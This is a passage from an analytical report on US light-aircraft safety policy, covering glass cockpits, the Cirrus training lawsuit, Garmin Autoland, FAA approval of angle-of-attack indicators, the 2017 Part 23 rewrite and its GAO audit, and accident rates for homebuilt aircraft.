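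Differences in how the airplanes were used may not fully explain the gap. AeroSafety World reports that fatal accident rates were equally low in both groups on instructional flights, but higher with glass cockpits on personal and business flights, in good weather as well as bad. Pilots in the glass-cockpit accidents were also more experienced on average. But the rates are based on few fatal accidents, so the size of the gap is uncertain. AOPA tracked more than 20,000 piston airplanes built from 1996 to 2010 and found that the largest differences were between classes of airplane. Simple models with less than 200 horsepower had the most accidents per hour but the fewest fatal ones.

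The screens can also fail in unfamiliar ways. In 2007 a pilot over New Mexico lost the airspeed, altitude and climb readings because of a blocked air intake. In an older cockpit, the blockage would have disabled only the airspeed dial. The NTSB concluded that general training was no longer enough and asked the FAA to require training on the specific equipment.

### Whether a maker must train its customers

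In December 2002 Gary Prokop, who had been flying a 1968 Cessna 172, bought an SR22. The price included two days of training, including a flight lesson on using the autopilot to get out of cloud. The instructor, who worked for a university foundation under contract to Cirrus, said he had given the lesson, but it was not marked on the training record. Prokop was not qualified to fly in cloud. A month later he took off before dawn in poor weather, became disoriented and crashed, killing himself and his passenger, James Kosak.

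In 2009 a jury assigned 37.5 percent of the fault each to Cirrus and the foundation, and 25 percent to Prokop. It set damages at $7.4 million for Kosak's family and $12 million for Prokop's. MPR News' *Court* (2012) put the award at more than $16 million, which fits a 25 percent reduction for Prokop's family. The 1994 limit on lawsuits did not protect Cirrus because the airplane was new.

An appeals court threw out the award in 2011, and the Minnesota Supreme Court agreed in *Glorvigen v. Cirrus Design Corporation* (2012). The judges held that a maker must warn users of dangers and give adequate instructions, and that Cirrus had done so in its handbooks and training manual. They wrote that no court had ever required a supplier to train its customers. Cirrus had promised the flight lesson in a contract, so failing to provide it could be a breach of contract but not negligence.

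Two justices dissented. Justice Paul Anderson argued that the adequacy of a warning was for the jury to decide, and jurors had heard that a pilot could not learn this maneuver on the ground. He objected that under the majority's rule no product could be dangerous enough to require more than written instructions. Cirrus's side had warned that even makers of coffee pots would otherwise have to give lessons. Anderson called that argument absurd, because the care a supplier owes depends on how dangerous the product is.

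The ruling removes one legal reason to train buyers. It also protects a maker that offers training from negligence claims when an instructor skips a lesson, which could make companies more willing to offer it. Cirrus expanded its training while the courts were lifting this liability, and later gave free lessons to people who bought its airplanes secondhand. Its poor reputation and pressure from owners seem to have influenced these decisions more than the lawsuit did.

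### Automatic landing

Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019 for emergencies in which the pilot cannot fly. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can engage automatically if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. Autoland then picks an airport, broadcasts its plans by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. The FAA first approved it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop, according to AIN's *Cirrus Unveils First Autoland-equipped Piston Aircraft*. In May 2025 Cirrus made it standard on the SR series, the first single-engine piston airplanes to have it.

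Autoland was first used in a real emergency on December 20, 2025, in a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air B200 flying from Aspen, Colorado. The system's automatic radio messages included the phrase "pilot incapacitation", and early accounts suggested that the airplane had landed itself with its crew incapacitated. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) quotes the FAA as saying only that the pilot had lost contact with controllers and that the system had activated.

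The operator, Buffalo River Aviation, gave a different account in AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). The airplane lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, and the two pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged automatically. The pilots were conscious and could have taken over, but they left it on because they were in cloud and ice over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The airplane landed safely near Denver. The flight shows that Autoland can handle a real emergency, but not that the pilots would have died without it.

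A shop had added Autoland to this King Air earlier that year under a supplemental type certificate, so the equipment is not limited to new airplanes. It is still rare, though. King Air Magazine put the number of aircraft with it at just over 1,700, less than 1 percent of the US general aviation fleet even if all of them were based there. Most owners of old piston airplanes cannot install it, and a new piston single now costs about a million dollars, according to Aviation Consumer's *Cirrus SR22 G7+*. Those owners can improve safety with cheaper devices that a mechanic can add to the airplane they already have.

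## Angle-of-attack indicators: approval rules for a cheap safety device

An angle-of-attack indicator is a small cockpit display, often a column of colored lights, that shows a pilot how close the wing is to stalling. A mechanic can add one to an old airplane for about $2,000. Owners of homebuilt airplanes have long been free to install one, but few certified light airplanes had one before 2014, when the FAA simplified approval of the device. The change gives some evidence of how much the earlier rules had limited its use.

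### How a wing stalls and how the indicator warns of it

The angle of attack is the angle between the oncoming air and the wing's chord, a straight line from its front edge to its back edge. As the pilot raises the nose, the angle increases and so does the lift, up to a critical angle. Beyond that angle the air breaks away from the top of the wing, lift drops and drag rises. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, and the aircraft loses altitude.

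For a given flap setting, a wing stalls at about the same angle of attack, but the speed at which it stalls varies. Pilots usually judge their margin above the stall from the airspeed indicator, whose markings assume a fully loaded airplane in straight flight. In a level turn the wing must turn the airplane as well as hold it up, so it needs a larger angle of attack than in straight flight at the same speed.

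Deters, LeSage and Stevens (2018), in *Cumulative System Evaluation Report of 10 Commercial Off-the-Shelf Angle-of-Attack Sensors*, a flight-test report for the FAA, measure the angle on a scale from 0, where the wing gives no lift, to 1, where it stalls. In straight flight the value is the square of the stall speed *Vs* divided by the actual speed *V*. In a turn it also rises with the load factor *n*, which is 1 in straight flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees:

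angle used = n × (Vs / V)²

The table applies this to a Cessna 172 that stalls at 48 knots with its flaps down and approaches the runway at 1.3 times that speed, about 62 knots.

| Bank angle in a level turn | Stall speed | Share of the available angle in use at 62 knots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 knots | 59% |
| 30 degrees | 52 knots | 68% |
| 45 degrees | 57 knots | 84% |
| 60 degrees | 68 knots | over 100%: the wing stalls |

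A pilot who overshoots the last turn before landing and tightens it can stall at a speed that is safe in straight flight. Most light airplanes have a horn or light that comes on shortly before a stall, but it doesn't show the margin before then. An angle-of-attack indicator shows the margin shrinking, typically from green through yellow to red. It measures the angle with a small vane that turns with the airflow or a probe that compares the air pressure at two holes.

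Stalls are the most common form of loss of control in flight. According to Dillman, Pruchnicki and colleagues (2018), in *Angle of Attack Equipment in General Aviation Operations*, a joint FAA and industry team reviewed 2,472 fatal accidents from 2001 to 2010 and attributed 1,259 of them, just over half, to loss of control. The NTSB (2017) attributed nearly 48 percent of fatal fixed-wing accidents from 2008 to 2014, and 1,194 deaths, to loss of control. Fala (2022), in *An Analysis of Fixed-Wing Stall-Type Accidents in the United States*, reviewed six decades of NTSB records and found that 40 to 50 percent of stall accidents are fatal, more than twice the share for accidents in general, and that the proportion of stall accidents that are fatal has not improved.

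### What the device cost before 2014

Some electronic displays for homebuilt airplanes, which need no type certificate, could show angle of attack. One of them, the Dynon EFIS-D10A, sold for less than $2,300 and also showed attitude, airspeed, altitude and heading.

Indicators for certified airplanes had also been on sale for years, but buying and installing them involved extra cost and trouble, according to EAA's *FAA Relaxed AoA Policy for GA Aircraft* (2014). (The Experimental Aircraft Association, or EAA, represents people who build their own airplanes.) Part 23 had no standard for the device, so a maker had to meet general rules on stall warnings, electronic displays, lighting, radio interference and the effects of failures. Two industry standards also applied, one for testing equipment against conditions such as heat and vibration, and one for software. Meeting these requirements is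 a fixed cost, which is hard to recover on a cheap product with a small market.

Avionics Today's *FAA Alters Angle of Attack for Crash Prevention* (2014) called regulatory cost the primary barrier, but there seems to be no published figure for what approval cost a maker. The available prices suggest a smaller effect than one might expect. Dillman and colleagues paid $1,856 for an Alpha Systems indicator in October 2013, four months before the FAA changed its policy. They later estimated $1,690 for the same brand with a mount, plus $255 to $425 for a mechanic's labor. The price of this established product changed little, so any savings for owners came mostly from less paperwork or from choosing one of the newer, cheaper brands. After 2014, prices ranged from about $300 to more than $3,000, according to FLYING's *Ultimate Issue*.

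### The simplified approval of 2014

The General Aviation Joint Steering Committee, a partnership between the FAA and industry that now tracks accident rates under a different name, pressed for change. After studying loss of control, it recommended indicators for new airplanes and those already flying. The FAA responded with a four-page memorandum, Hempe and Seipel (2014), *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems*.

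Under the memo, a maker writes to one FAA office in Illinois and describes its device. It certifies that the device meets an ASTM International consensus standard and comes from a factory with a proper quality system. The FAA may accept this certification and issue a letter of approval without auditing the factory, though it keeps the right to inspect. A mechanic then decides whether the device suits a particular airplane and can usually install it as a minor alteration.

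The FAA could accept so little proof because of the limits it put on the device:

- It must stand alone, sharing nothing with the airplane's certified systems except electrical power.
- It must not replace the existing stall warning, or conflict with it.
- It must carry a label saying that it is not a primary flight instrument.
- Pilots may not use it to justify slower approaches or shorter landings.

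If the indicator goes blank, the pilot should be no worse off than in an airplane without one. That argument is weaker if the indicator shows more stall margin than the wing has, because a pilot may come to rely on it.

The FAA's small-airplane staff had concerns about the policy, and the agency paid for tests in which Deters and colleagues flew ten indicators alongside calibrated instruments on three types of airplane. Most gave safe indications throughout, but some that makers had sold under the 2014 policy falsely showed a positive margin. Some errors came from probes that did not correct for airspeed. The pressure difference between a probe's two holes depends on speed as well as angle, so these probes gave wrong readings when the airplane's weight or load factor changed.

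The ASTM standard sets no minimum accuracy. A maker only has to state its device's accuracy and confirm the figure by testing, so a poor indicator could qualify. Deters and colleagues did not name the products they tested, so owners could not learn from the report which ones to avoid.

### The two approvals of 2016

The FAA extended the approach in *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016). The policy covers equipment for small airplanes and helicopters that is meant to make flying measurably safer but that no federal rule requires. AVweb's *FAA Eases Safety Gear Approvals* lists traffic and terrain warnings, attitude indicators and autopilots as equipment that could qualify. An approval makes a product eligible for installation but does not approve the installation itself. If the installation is a major change, the owner may still need a supplemental type certificate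 or an individual approval from a local FAA office.

Some of the products were modest. *Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, Croft's FAA article on how the policy was working, leads with a sun visor for the Piper Navajo.

The approval of the Dynon display in April 2016 let owners replace the airplane's primary attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level and the nose is up or down, whereas the 2014 memo only let them add an instrument. Makers of such instruments normally had to meet a technical standard order, the FAA's minimum performance standard for a type of equipment. The Dynon was the first avionics product to receive this kind of authorization without one, according to AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016).

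EAA, not Dynon, got the EFIS-D10A approved through a supplemental type certificate. The certificate first covered the Cessna 150, 152 and 172 and two Piper families, all common trainers. By July, EAA (2016) had added more models and was selling its members the right to use the certificate for $100. Dynon Avionics' *EFIS-D10A Now STC Approved* (2016) explains that an owner could then replace a mechanical instrument with an electronic one that has no moving parts and its own backup battery, and can also show angle of attack. The hardware came from the homebuilt market, but owners of certified airplanes had lacked someone willing to pay for the approval once and spread the cost over thousands of airplanes.

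### How many airplanes got one

Four new indicators appeared at EAA's annual show in July 2014, five months after the memo, according to the General Aviation Joint Steering Committee's *Angle of Attack Indicator Update* (2017). More followed, and some manufacturers began offering them on new airplanes. This quick response is the best evidence that the old rules had kept products off the market.

There is much less evidence on how many owners bought the indicators. AOPA's co-chair of an industry working group said around 2014 that general aviation made "very little use" of them. Hoffmann (2016) wrote in an FAA magazine article, *A Long Term Plan of "Attack"*, that many aircraft now had them. But Campbell (2019) wrote in *A Review of Angle-of-Attack Display Research From 1958–2014* that adoption in light aircraft was still at an early stage. The committee said in 2017 that it would gather installation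 numbers from manufacturers, but it does not appear to have published any. FLYING's columnist, who has written about aviation since 1968, knew of no adoption figure and no study of the effect on accidents.

Ten years after the memo, the FAA was still urging owners to install the devices. Its December 2024 bulletin, reprinted in Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *FAA SAIB 2024-07* (2025), recommends indicators and training for small airplanes but does not require either.

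### Whether the indicators prevent stalls

The strongest results come from the armed forces. Campbell reports that the US Navy, which lands airplanes on carriers close to their stalling speed, found that indicators virtually eliminated accidents in which pilots raised the nose too early on takeoff. The Air Force studied the indicators after losing 35 T-38 jet trainers in stall-related accidents, and nearly all the pilots found angle of attack more useful than airspeed for recovering from a stall. These military pilots were thoroughly trained with the instrument and often flew close to a stall, which private pilots seldom do on purpose.

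Early research in light aircraft was less encouraging. In 1968 the FAA trained one group of students with an indicator and another without. The groups did not differ overall, though the students with the indicator did better in slow flight and on some approaches. A similar study the next year found no difference. In 1971 NASA had pilots fly by angle of attack instead of airspeed, and they did no better and sometimes worse. The pilots still wanted the information, and all of them thought it useful as a stall warning.

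After the 2014 policy, researchers at the University of North Dakota compared airplanes with and without indicators. Pilots with the device lowered the nose about 0.7 degrees more in the turn toward the runway, where many fatal stalls begin, and a larger set of flights later showed the same pattern. The change was small but in the right direction, and the researchers did not measure how often pilots stalled. The equipped airplanes also flew through a wider range of load factors, which could mean that some pilots maneuvered harder.

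Dillman and colleagues ran the most careful test, at three universities, with private pilots who had 50 to 200 flight hours. They randomly assigned each pilot to get training and the display, training only, the display only, or neither. They then added up the second-by-second changes in flight path angle over the last 30 seconds of each approach, so a lower total meant a steadier approach.

The display made no significant difference on normal approaches. At one university, where many of the pilots were new to the airplane, those with the display flew steadier approaches when engine power was available. At another, untrained pilots with the display were the least steady when the instructor simulated an engine failure, perhaps because the display distracted them.

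The researchers also looked at 49 approaches to runways without guidance lights. They concluded that more exposure to the subject, through training and the display, made these approaches steadier, and the steering committee repeated the conclusion in its update. The data do not support it well. Pilots with both the training and the display did best, but pilots with neither did better than those with only one. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, even at a lenient threshold that chance alone would pass one time in ten. With so many comparisons at that threshold, the single favorable result for pilots in an unfamiliar airplane could also be luck.

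Most of the participants were also flight students who flew often, so they were probably among the pilots who needed help least. For safety, the researchers could not let anyone get close to a stall near the ground, and they recommended simulators for future work. In its 2024 bulletin, the FAA nonetheless tells owners that research has shown the devices help pilots prevent stalls, citing three studies that date from 1969 to 1977.

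### What the delay cost

While so few airplanes have an angle-of-attack indicator, accident figures are unlikely to show whether it prevents fatal accidents. Suppose that a quarter of about 250 fatal accidents a year begin with a stall, that one airplane in ten has an indicator, and that the indicator prevents a quarter of the fatal stalls in those airplanes. The last two figures are invented for illustration. The indicator would then prevent one or two fatal accidents a year, while chance moves the annual total by about 16 in either direction.

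On the same assumptions, approving the indicators ten years earlier would have prevented about 15 fatal accidents in all. If every airplane had been equipped with one, the figure would be about 150, but no voluntary policy has come close to universal installation. If the indicators do not prevent stalls, the delay caused no deaths. Nothing published so far rules out any of these figures.

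## The 2017 rewrite of the design rules for small airplanes

The policies of 2014 and 2016 helped owners add devices to airplanes they already had. A company with a new design still had to meet Part 23, which the FAA had been amending since 1965. In December 2016 the FAA published a rule that rewrote nearly all of Part 23, effective August 30, 2017. The old version mostly prescribed how to build an airplane, while the new one sets the results a design must achieve and leaves the method open. AIN's *Huerta* (2016) quotes FAA administrator Michael Huerta predicting "a new era of safety and a new era of innovation" in general aviation.

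### What was wrong with the old Part 23

The FAA began reviewing Part 23 in 2008, together with pilots' and manufacturers' groups, and published the results in July 2009 at EAA's annual show, according to AOPA's *Study lays framework for Part 23 overhaul*. The reviewers' main criticism was that Part 23 sorted airplanes by weight and type of engine. This had made sense when nearly all light airplanes were simple. When manufacturers began building fast, complicated light airplanes, the FAA responded with stricter requirements, often borrowed from the rules for airliners. Some of those requirements ended up applying to simple, slow airplanes as well, as the FAA (2016) explained when it published the new rule. At public meetings in 2010, people mostly asked the FAA to make simple, entry-level airplanes cheaper and quicker to certify.

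In 2011 the FAA set up a committee of manufacturers, aviation associations and its own staff, with foreign regulators as observers. In its June 2013 report, which the FAA published with the committee's charter as *14 CFR Part 23 Reorganization Aviation Rulemaking Committee* (2011), the committee called outdated, prescriptive rules the major barrier both to safer new airplanes and to safety improvements in old ones. The FAA's exceptions for unusual designs were slow and unpredictable, so the industry generally believed that the only way to limit the business risk of a certification project was to avoid novel designs.

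The committee's goal was "twice the safety at half the cost". It expected to reach this only if the FAA adopted all its recommendations, and warned that adopting only some of them would bring modest gains. Many of the recommendations had nothing to do with Part 23. For example, the committee found that the FAA's internal orders on how to run a certification project raised costs significantly, while the regulations behind them did not. It also proposed a new category for older airplanes that owners do not fly for hire, with lighter rules on maintenance and alterations. The final rule covered the design standards and some smaller matters, but did not create the new category.

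Congress acted before the FAA had decided. Its *Small Airplane Revitalization Act of 2013* noted that the country had lost an average of 10,000 active private pilots a year since 2003, partly because of a lack of affordable new small airplanes. It ordered the FAA to write rules that would improve safety and cut certification costs, set safety objectives that would encourage innovation, replace prescriptive rules with performance-based ones, and use consensus standards to spell out how a design could comply. The FAA missed the deadline of December 15, 2015 by a year.

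The FAA forecast much smaller gains than the committee had. It estimated that the rule would bring $27.8 million in benefits and cost $3.9 million. Safety accounted for $17.9 million of the benefits, and lower certification costs for the other $9.9 million. The Department of Transportation at the time valued preventing one death at more than $9 million, so the safety benefit was equivalent to preventing about two deaths. If a single new design costs tens of millions of dollars to certify, saving $9.9 million across the whole industry would cut certification costs by far less than half.

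### How a manufacturer complies with the new rules

The old Part 23 had 32 separate rules on the design and placement of various instruments and equipment. The new one replaces them with a single requirement that, in GAO's summary, instrument markings must be conspicuous and clearly indicate their function. A company designing a cockpit would now go through these steps:

1. It agrees with the FAA on the certification basis. For a new design, that has meant the new Part 23 since August 30, 2017.
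2. It proposes a means of compliance for the instrument rule. It can cite an ASTM standard, point to the 32 old rules, or write a method of its own.
3. The FAA decides whether a cockpit that follows the method would achieve the rule's safety purpose. If the FAA has already accepted the ASTM standard for this rule, the company can simply use it.
4. The company shows by tests, analysis or inspection that its cockpit meets the agreed method, and the FAA checks the evidence as it did before.

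At the end of the project, the manufacturer lists its methods in a public summary.

Most of the detail that used to be in federal regulations is now in standards, which a committee of engineers and regulators can update without the FAA having to change the regulations. The FAA still has to accept each new edition before manufacturers can rely on it. It had already used consensus standards in this way for light-sport aircraft.

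The rewrite gives designers of unconventional airplanes more new freedom than designers of conventional ones, who can keep following the old rules on most subjects. *Showing Compliance in an Amendment 64 World*, a conference talk by Textron Aviation flight-test engineers Gime and Lunds, reports that some of the company's projects do this. A designer with an unusual idea no longer has to ask for an exception but must still persuade the FAA that the method is safe. Cirrus, for example, would now propose its parachute as a means of compliance instead of seeking a finding of equivalent safety, and the FAA would still have to judge whether a parachute can substitute for spin recovery.

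The new rules also replace the old weight classes with four levels based on the number of passengers, plus divisions by speed. Higher levels generally bring more demanding tests, on the principle that the public expects more protection on a 19-seat commuter flight than an owner does in a private airplane. The 2013 committee had advised against writing tiers into the regulations because technology would outgrow them, as it had outgrown the weight classes. Textron soon had to do paperwork for the freight version of its Cessna SkyCourier that the 19-passenger version did not need. The freighter, a twin-engine airplane weighing 19,000 pounds, is in the lowest level because it carries no more than one passenger. The standards for that level assume a small airplane whose pilot needs no special training on the type, so they demand more proof that the airplane resists loss of control.

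### Stricter requirements for stalls and icing

The FAA meant to keep the required level of safety the same except in two areas, loss of control and icing, where it raised the standard. Airplanes must now behave better in a stall and make pilots more aware that one is approaching. To prevent loss of control, the FAA also added a requirement on the minimum speed at which a pilot can control a multi-engine airplane. The FAA does not accept the old rules on stalls and icing as a means of compliance, so a manufacturer that otherwise follows the old rules must use a newer method for these subjects.

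*FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* (Ryan, 2026) reports that, under the accepted standard, a single-engine airplane not approved for aerobatics must be able to enter a stall and recover with normal control movements, without rolling or turning more than 20 degrees. The FAA has been more cautious about new ways to show that an airplane resists spinning. In 2022 it declined to accept one such method for general use because the agency had too little experience with it, but it encouraged manufacturers to propose the method for their own projects. Gime and Lunds, who had to work out what this meant in practice, called the 2022 notice confusing. In November 2026 the FAA again withheld general acceptance from some provisions of this kind.

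The icing rules concern supercooled large drops, which stay liquid below the freezing point and can freeze on parts of the wing that ordinary ice protection does not reach. A manufacturer can show that its airplane flies safely in these conditions. If it does not, it must prohibit flight in them, give the pilot a way to detect them, and show that the airplane can avoid or leave them safely.

These requirements apply only to new designs, so nobody has to modify an airplane already flying. A company that wants to compete with the Cessna 172 must meet a stall standard that the 172 never had to meet, which adds to the cost difference behind the entrenchment argument. The stricter standard may still be worth having, because stalls cause many deaths, but it can save lives only if manufacturers certify new designs and pilots buy them.

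### The 2020 audit

Congress asked GAO to examine how the FAA was applying the rule. The auditors interviewed staff in four of the FAA's eight certification offices, along with 13 manufacturers and four associations. The four offices handled 22 of the 29 projects known at the time. The FAA estimated the number of projects as of July 28, 2020, almost three years after the rule took effect.

| Type of approval | Completed | In process | Expected |
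|---|---|---|---|
| New type certificate | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Amended type certificate | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Supplemental type certificate | 11 | 3 | 0 |

The completed approvals were all modifications to existing airplanes, so those airplanes received the rule's first safety benefits. One company, for example, won approval for electronic displays that replace instruments driven by a vacuum pump, which can fail in cloud and leave the pilot without a horizon reference. The Department of Transportation told GAO that the new rules had also sped up approval of inflatable restraints.

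For new designs, FAA staff and manufacturers told GAO that certification could take longer than under the old rules. One applicant said the FAA had taken two years to fully approve its means of compliance. These were impressions from interviews, since the FAA had no measure of the rule's effects on safety, cost or innovation and no plan to create one.

Much of the delay came from one FAA branch that had to accept every new standard and every unusual method. It accepted the first set of ASTM standards in 2018, then made no decision on any others until September 2020, while ASTM issued four updates. In April 2019 the FAA reassigned the person who coordinated these reviews and gave the work to someone who already had other duties. The FAA also sent too few staff to the meetings where engineers write the standards, partly because it lacked money. The branch had never assessed how many people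 it needed.

Staff also lacked instructions. The FAA had postponed the rule's effective date by eight months to train people and write guidance, but reviewers told GAO that the training was too general. No document showed which ASTM standards satisfied which rules, so applicants had to work it out themselves. Staff at one office said an applicant had produced ten times as much documentation as it would have under the old system. Some reviewers and companies also duplicated some work by checking designs against the old rules, in case the new method had missed something.

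### What has happened since the audit

GAO made seven recommendations and has closed all of them as implemented, according to GAO's record of the FAA's responses.

| GAO's recommendation | The FAA's response |
|---|---|
| Assess the staff needed | A workforce plan covering certification work, which GAO accepted in September 2024 |
| Link the ASTM standards to the rules | A table of links, March 2022 |
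| Set procedures for reviewing means of compliance | A guide in June 2022 and a memo on who approves what in April 2023 |
| Explain how staff should document concerns | Flow charts and a job aid, which GAO received in April 2026 |
| Collect feedback from staff | A feedback form, September 2022 |
| Track which projects use the new rules | A new field in the FAA's project database, 2024 |
| Measure the rule's effects | Three measures, which GAO received in March 2025 |

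The first airplane the FAA approved under the new rules was the SkyCourier, a cargo and commuter airplane whose first customer was FedEx. Textron Aviation's *The next big thing in flight has arrived* (2022) announced the approval on March 14, 2022. The FAA published the table linking standards to rules three days before the announcement and its *Part 23 Amendment 23-64 Implementation Procedures Guide* three months after it, so Textron did most of the work without either. Its engineers needed more than 18 months to write the certification plan. They had to revise it several times, sometimes because a team realized on its third or fourth reading of a standard that it required a flight test.

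Textron had announced the SkyCourier in November 2017, a little over four years before its approval. The Cirrus SR20 took about as long under the old rules, from 1994 to 1998. The comparison is rough, because the SkyCourier is a much larger airplane from a far more experienced company, and the pandemic interrupted its development. But it provides no evidence that the new rules made approval faster for their first user.

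Few other airplanes have followed. In March 2025 the FAA told GAO that only a very small number of airplanes approved under the new rules were in service, and that it would be quite some time before it could compare their accident record with that of older designs. Several projects are still under way:

- Textron's Beechcraft Denali, a single-engine turboprop announced in 2016, first flew in November 2021. Its test fleet had flown more than 4,200 hours by late October 2026, and Textron expects the airplane to enter service in 2027, according to AIN's *Aircraft Programs Ramping Up in the Americas* (2026).
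- The eFlyer 2, a battery-powered trainer from Bye Aerospace, received the FAA certificate it needed for flight testing in September 2026, as Godlewski (2026), in *Bye eFlyer 2 Gets FAA Special Airworthiness Certificate*, reported.
- Electra's EL9, a hybrid-electric airplane that needs only a very short runway, had its certification basis settled in July 2026, according to Daleo (2026), in *FAA Awards Certification Basis for Electra's 'Ultra Short' Hybrid-Electric Aircraft*.

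None of these is a simple four-seater with a piston engine, the kind of airplane for which people had asked for relief in 2010.

Europe rewrote its small-airplane rules along the same lines. The FAA adopted a numbering system that EASA had proposed, so that each rule has the same number in both sets of rules. The aim was to let a manufacturer certify a design once and have other countries accept it with little extra work. About a year after the FAA approved the SkyCourier, Textron was still completing its first foreign approval, in Brazil. There appears to be no European equivalent of GAO's audit, so it is unclear whether EASA handled the change better.

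### Why so few new airplanes have appeared

The rule has been in effect for more than nine years, about twice as long as the SkyCourier or the SR20 took to develop and certify, so its newness is no longer a sufficient answer.

Much of the slow start came from the FAA's shortage of staff and instructions, which caused both the two-year wait and the gap in accepting standards. Both problems have eased. The agency accepted the 2023 edition of the main ASTM standard 15 months after its release (*Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards*, 2024). It accepted the next edition in a notice of the same title (2025), and another in November 2026. The FAA also told GAO that it now takes less time to approve applications under the new rules. But that compares recent projects with the troubled early ones, so it does not show that approval is faster than it was before 2017.

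Another of the FAA's measures is even weaker. The agency reported in March 2025 that it had issued no special conditions or exemptions for airplanes under the new rules, and offered this as evidence on innovation. But the new system was designed to make such exceptions unnecessary by letting applicants propose their own methods, so the count would have fallen to near zero even if nobody had proposed anything new. It also leaves out the time the FAA and applicants spend negotiating over those methods.

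The rule probably accounts for some of the delay. Broad requirements leave more to negotiate at the start of a project, and different companies and FAA offices may use different editions of a standard. The standards are also copyrighted, so a manufacturer cannot simply email a page to a supplier or to the FAA. Gime and Lunds nonetheless said that the new system is easier in many ways and gives designers more flexibility. One company developing an air taxi told GAO that without the new rules it would have sought its first certification in another country. In 2022 the FAA moved aircraft that take off vertically into a separate class, so some of the most novel projects may never appear in the Part 23 count.

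Weak demand best explains the lack of new piston airplanes, because neither staffing nor the wording of the rules would have stopped a manufacturer from using the old methods for most of a conventional design. Congress had blamed the loss of pilots partly on a lack of affordable new airplanes, but fewer pilots also means fewer buyers. One person GAO interviewed said the number of applications for new designs often depends on the market.

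By a rough calculation, cheaper approval would save an established company little on each airplane. Suppose again that a new design costs $50 million to develop and certify, and that its maker wins a fifth of the piston market for ten years. At the 2025 level of 1,782 deliveries a year, the maker would sell about 3,560 airplanes and have to recover $14,000 on each. Halving the whole $50 million would save $7,000 per airplane, less than 1 percent of the price of a new Cirrus SR22. A newcomer selling 50 airplanes a year over the same ten years would have to recover $100,000 on each, and the same cut would save it $50,000. The committee's promised savings would therefore have helped small newcomers most, but those companies are also the least able to spend 18 months writing a certification plan, or to pay their engineers for two years while the FAA considers a new method.

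## Homebuilt and light-sport aircraft: flying without full certification

Even after the 2017 rewrite, a company needs a type certificate to sell a standard airplane. But amateurs can build and fly their own aircraft without one, and since 2004 manufacturers have been able to sell light-sport aircraft by declaring that the aircraft meet industry standards.

### The rules for homebuilts

US regulators created a category for amateur-built aircraft in 1952. Its main condition is that amateurs do more than half of the fabrication and assembly, for their own education or recreation. The FAA publishes a list of kits that leave the buyer enough work to qualify, but it does not evaluate whether a kit makes a safe airplane, according to the NTSB's *The Safety of Experimental Amateur-Built Aircraft* (2012).

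When the airplane is finished, an FAA inspector or an FAA-authorized private inspector reviews the builder's records and looks the airplane over once. Canada also requires an inspection before the skin hides the structure, but the United States dropped that requirement in 1990. After the final inspection, the airplane enters a test period, normally 25 hours if it has a certified combination of engine and propeller and 40 hours if it does not. The pilot must stay over open water or thinly populated land and carry no passengers until the period ends. The builder ends it by writing in the logbook that the airplane is controllable and safe, and nobody has to check the test data.

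After that the owner may carry passengers, but not for pay. The airplane needs an inspection every year, which the original builder can do with a special certificate. The FAA therefore protects the public mainly by limiting how people use a homebuilt, and leaves the design to the builder.

### Composites, engines and electronics

From 1989 to 1992 Americans registered more new kit aircraft than factory-built single-engine ones. Factory production was close to its lowest point, so the comparison exaggerates the popularity of kits, but homebuilding kept growing afterward. Between 2001 and 2010 active homebuilts rose from 16,700 to 21,300. Comparable factory aircraft stayed at about 132,000 over the same period, and their flying hours fell by a third.

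Kit companies didn't have to pay for a type certificate, so they could try new shapes and materials and sell kits in small numbers. In the 1970s the designer Burt Rutan sold plans for small airplanes that amateurs built by carving foam and covering it with fiberglass and resin. Lancair and Glasair later sold kits with molded composite parts. AOPA credits these two companies and Van's Aircraft, which works mostly in aluminum, with airplanes that are much faster and more efficient than older factory designs and cost far less.

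Composites were in use before homebuilders adopted them. The FAA certified a composite airplane, the Windecker Eagle, in 1969, but few were sold. Kit sales gave small companies income while they learned to work with composites. Cirrus sold a composite kit before it developed the SR20, and Lancair based the certified Columbia on one of its kits.

Homebuilders also tried engines that manufacturers could not have used without a long approval process. EAA surveyed owners in 2011 for the NTSB's study and received 4,923 usable replies. About a fifth of the plans-built airplanes in the survey had converted car engines, and many others had light aircraft engines without a type certificate.

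Electronic displays also spread quickly. They were in 16 percent of the homebuilts that respondents had bought secondhand, 35 percent of those they had finished building and 58 percent of those still under construction. The Dynon display that EAA got approved for old Cessnas in 2016 came from this market.

### Accident rates

The NTSB compared homebuilts with similar factory-built aircraft, mostly single-engine piston airplanes, on personal and business flights. From 2001 to 2010, homebuilts had 2.5 to 3 times as many accidents and about 4 times as many fatal accidents per flight hour. The gap was slightly narrower in 2010.

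| 2010 | Homebuilt | Comparable factory-built |
|---|---|---|
| Active aircraft | 21,300 | 131,700 |
| Hours flown | 0.9 million | 7.7 million |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 21.17 | 9.49 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 5.27 | 1.56 |
| Accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 9.07 | 5.54 |
| Fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft | 2.26 | 0.91 |

Kitplanes' *Amateur-Built Aircraft Safety Study* describes an intense reaction among homebuilders and confusion about where the data came from. The flight hours are estimates from the FAA's survey of owners, so some doubt is fair. But homebuilts still had about 2.5 times as many fatal accidents per aircraft as factory-built aircraft, a comparison that does not depend on hours. The NTSB also thought its method had probably undercounted flying by factory-built aircraft, which would make the true gap per hour wider.

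### How much of the risk comes from the airplane

Few homebuilts broke up because their structure was too weak. Their fatal accidents began with loss of control in flight 44 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the factory-built group. They began with a failure of the engine or another system 24 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent. These shares cover the whole decade, so applying them to the 2010 rates gives a rough idea of where the extra deaths came from.

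| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Homebuilt | Factory-built | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control in flight | 2.31 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
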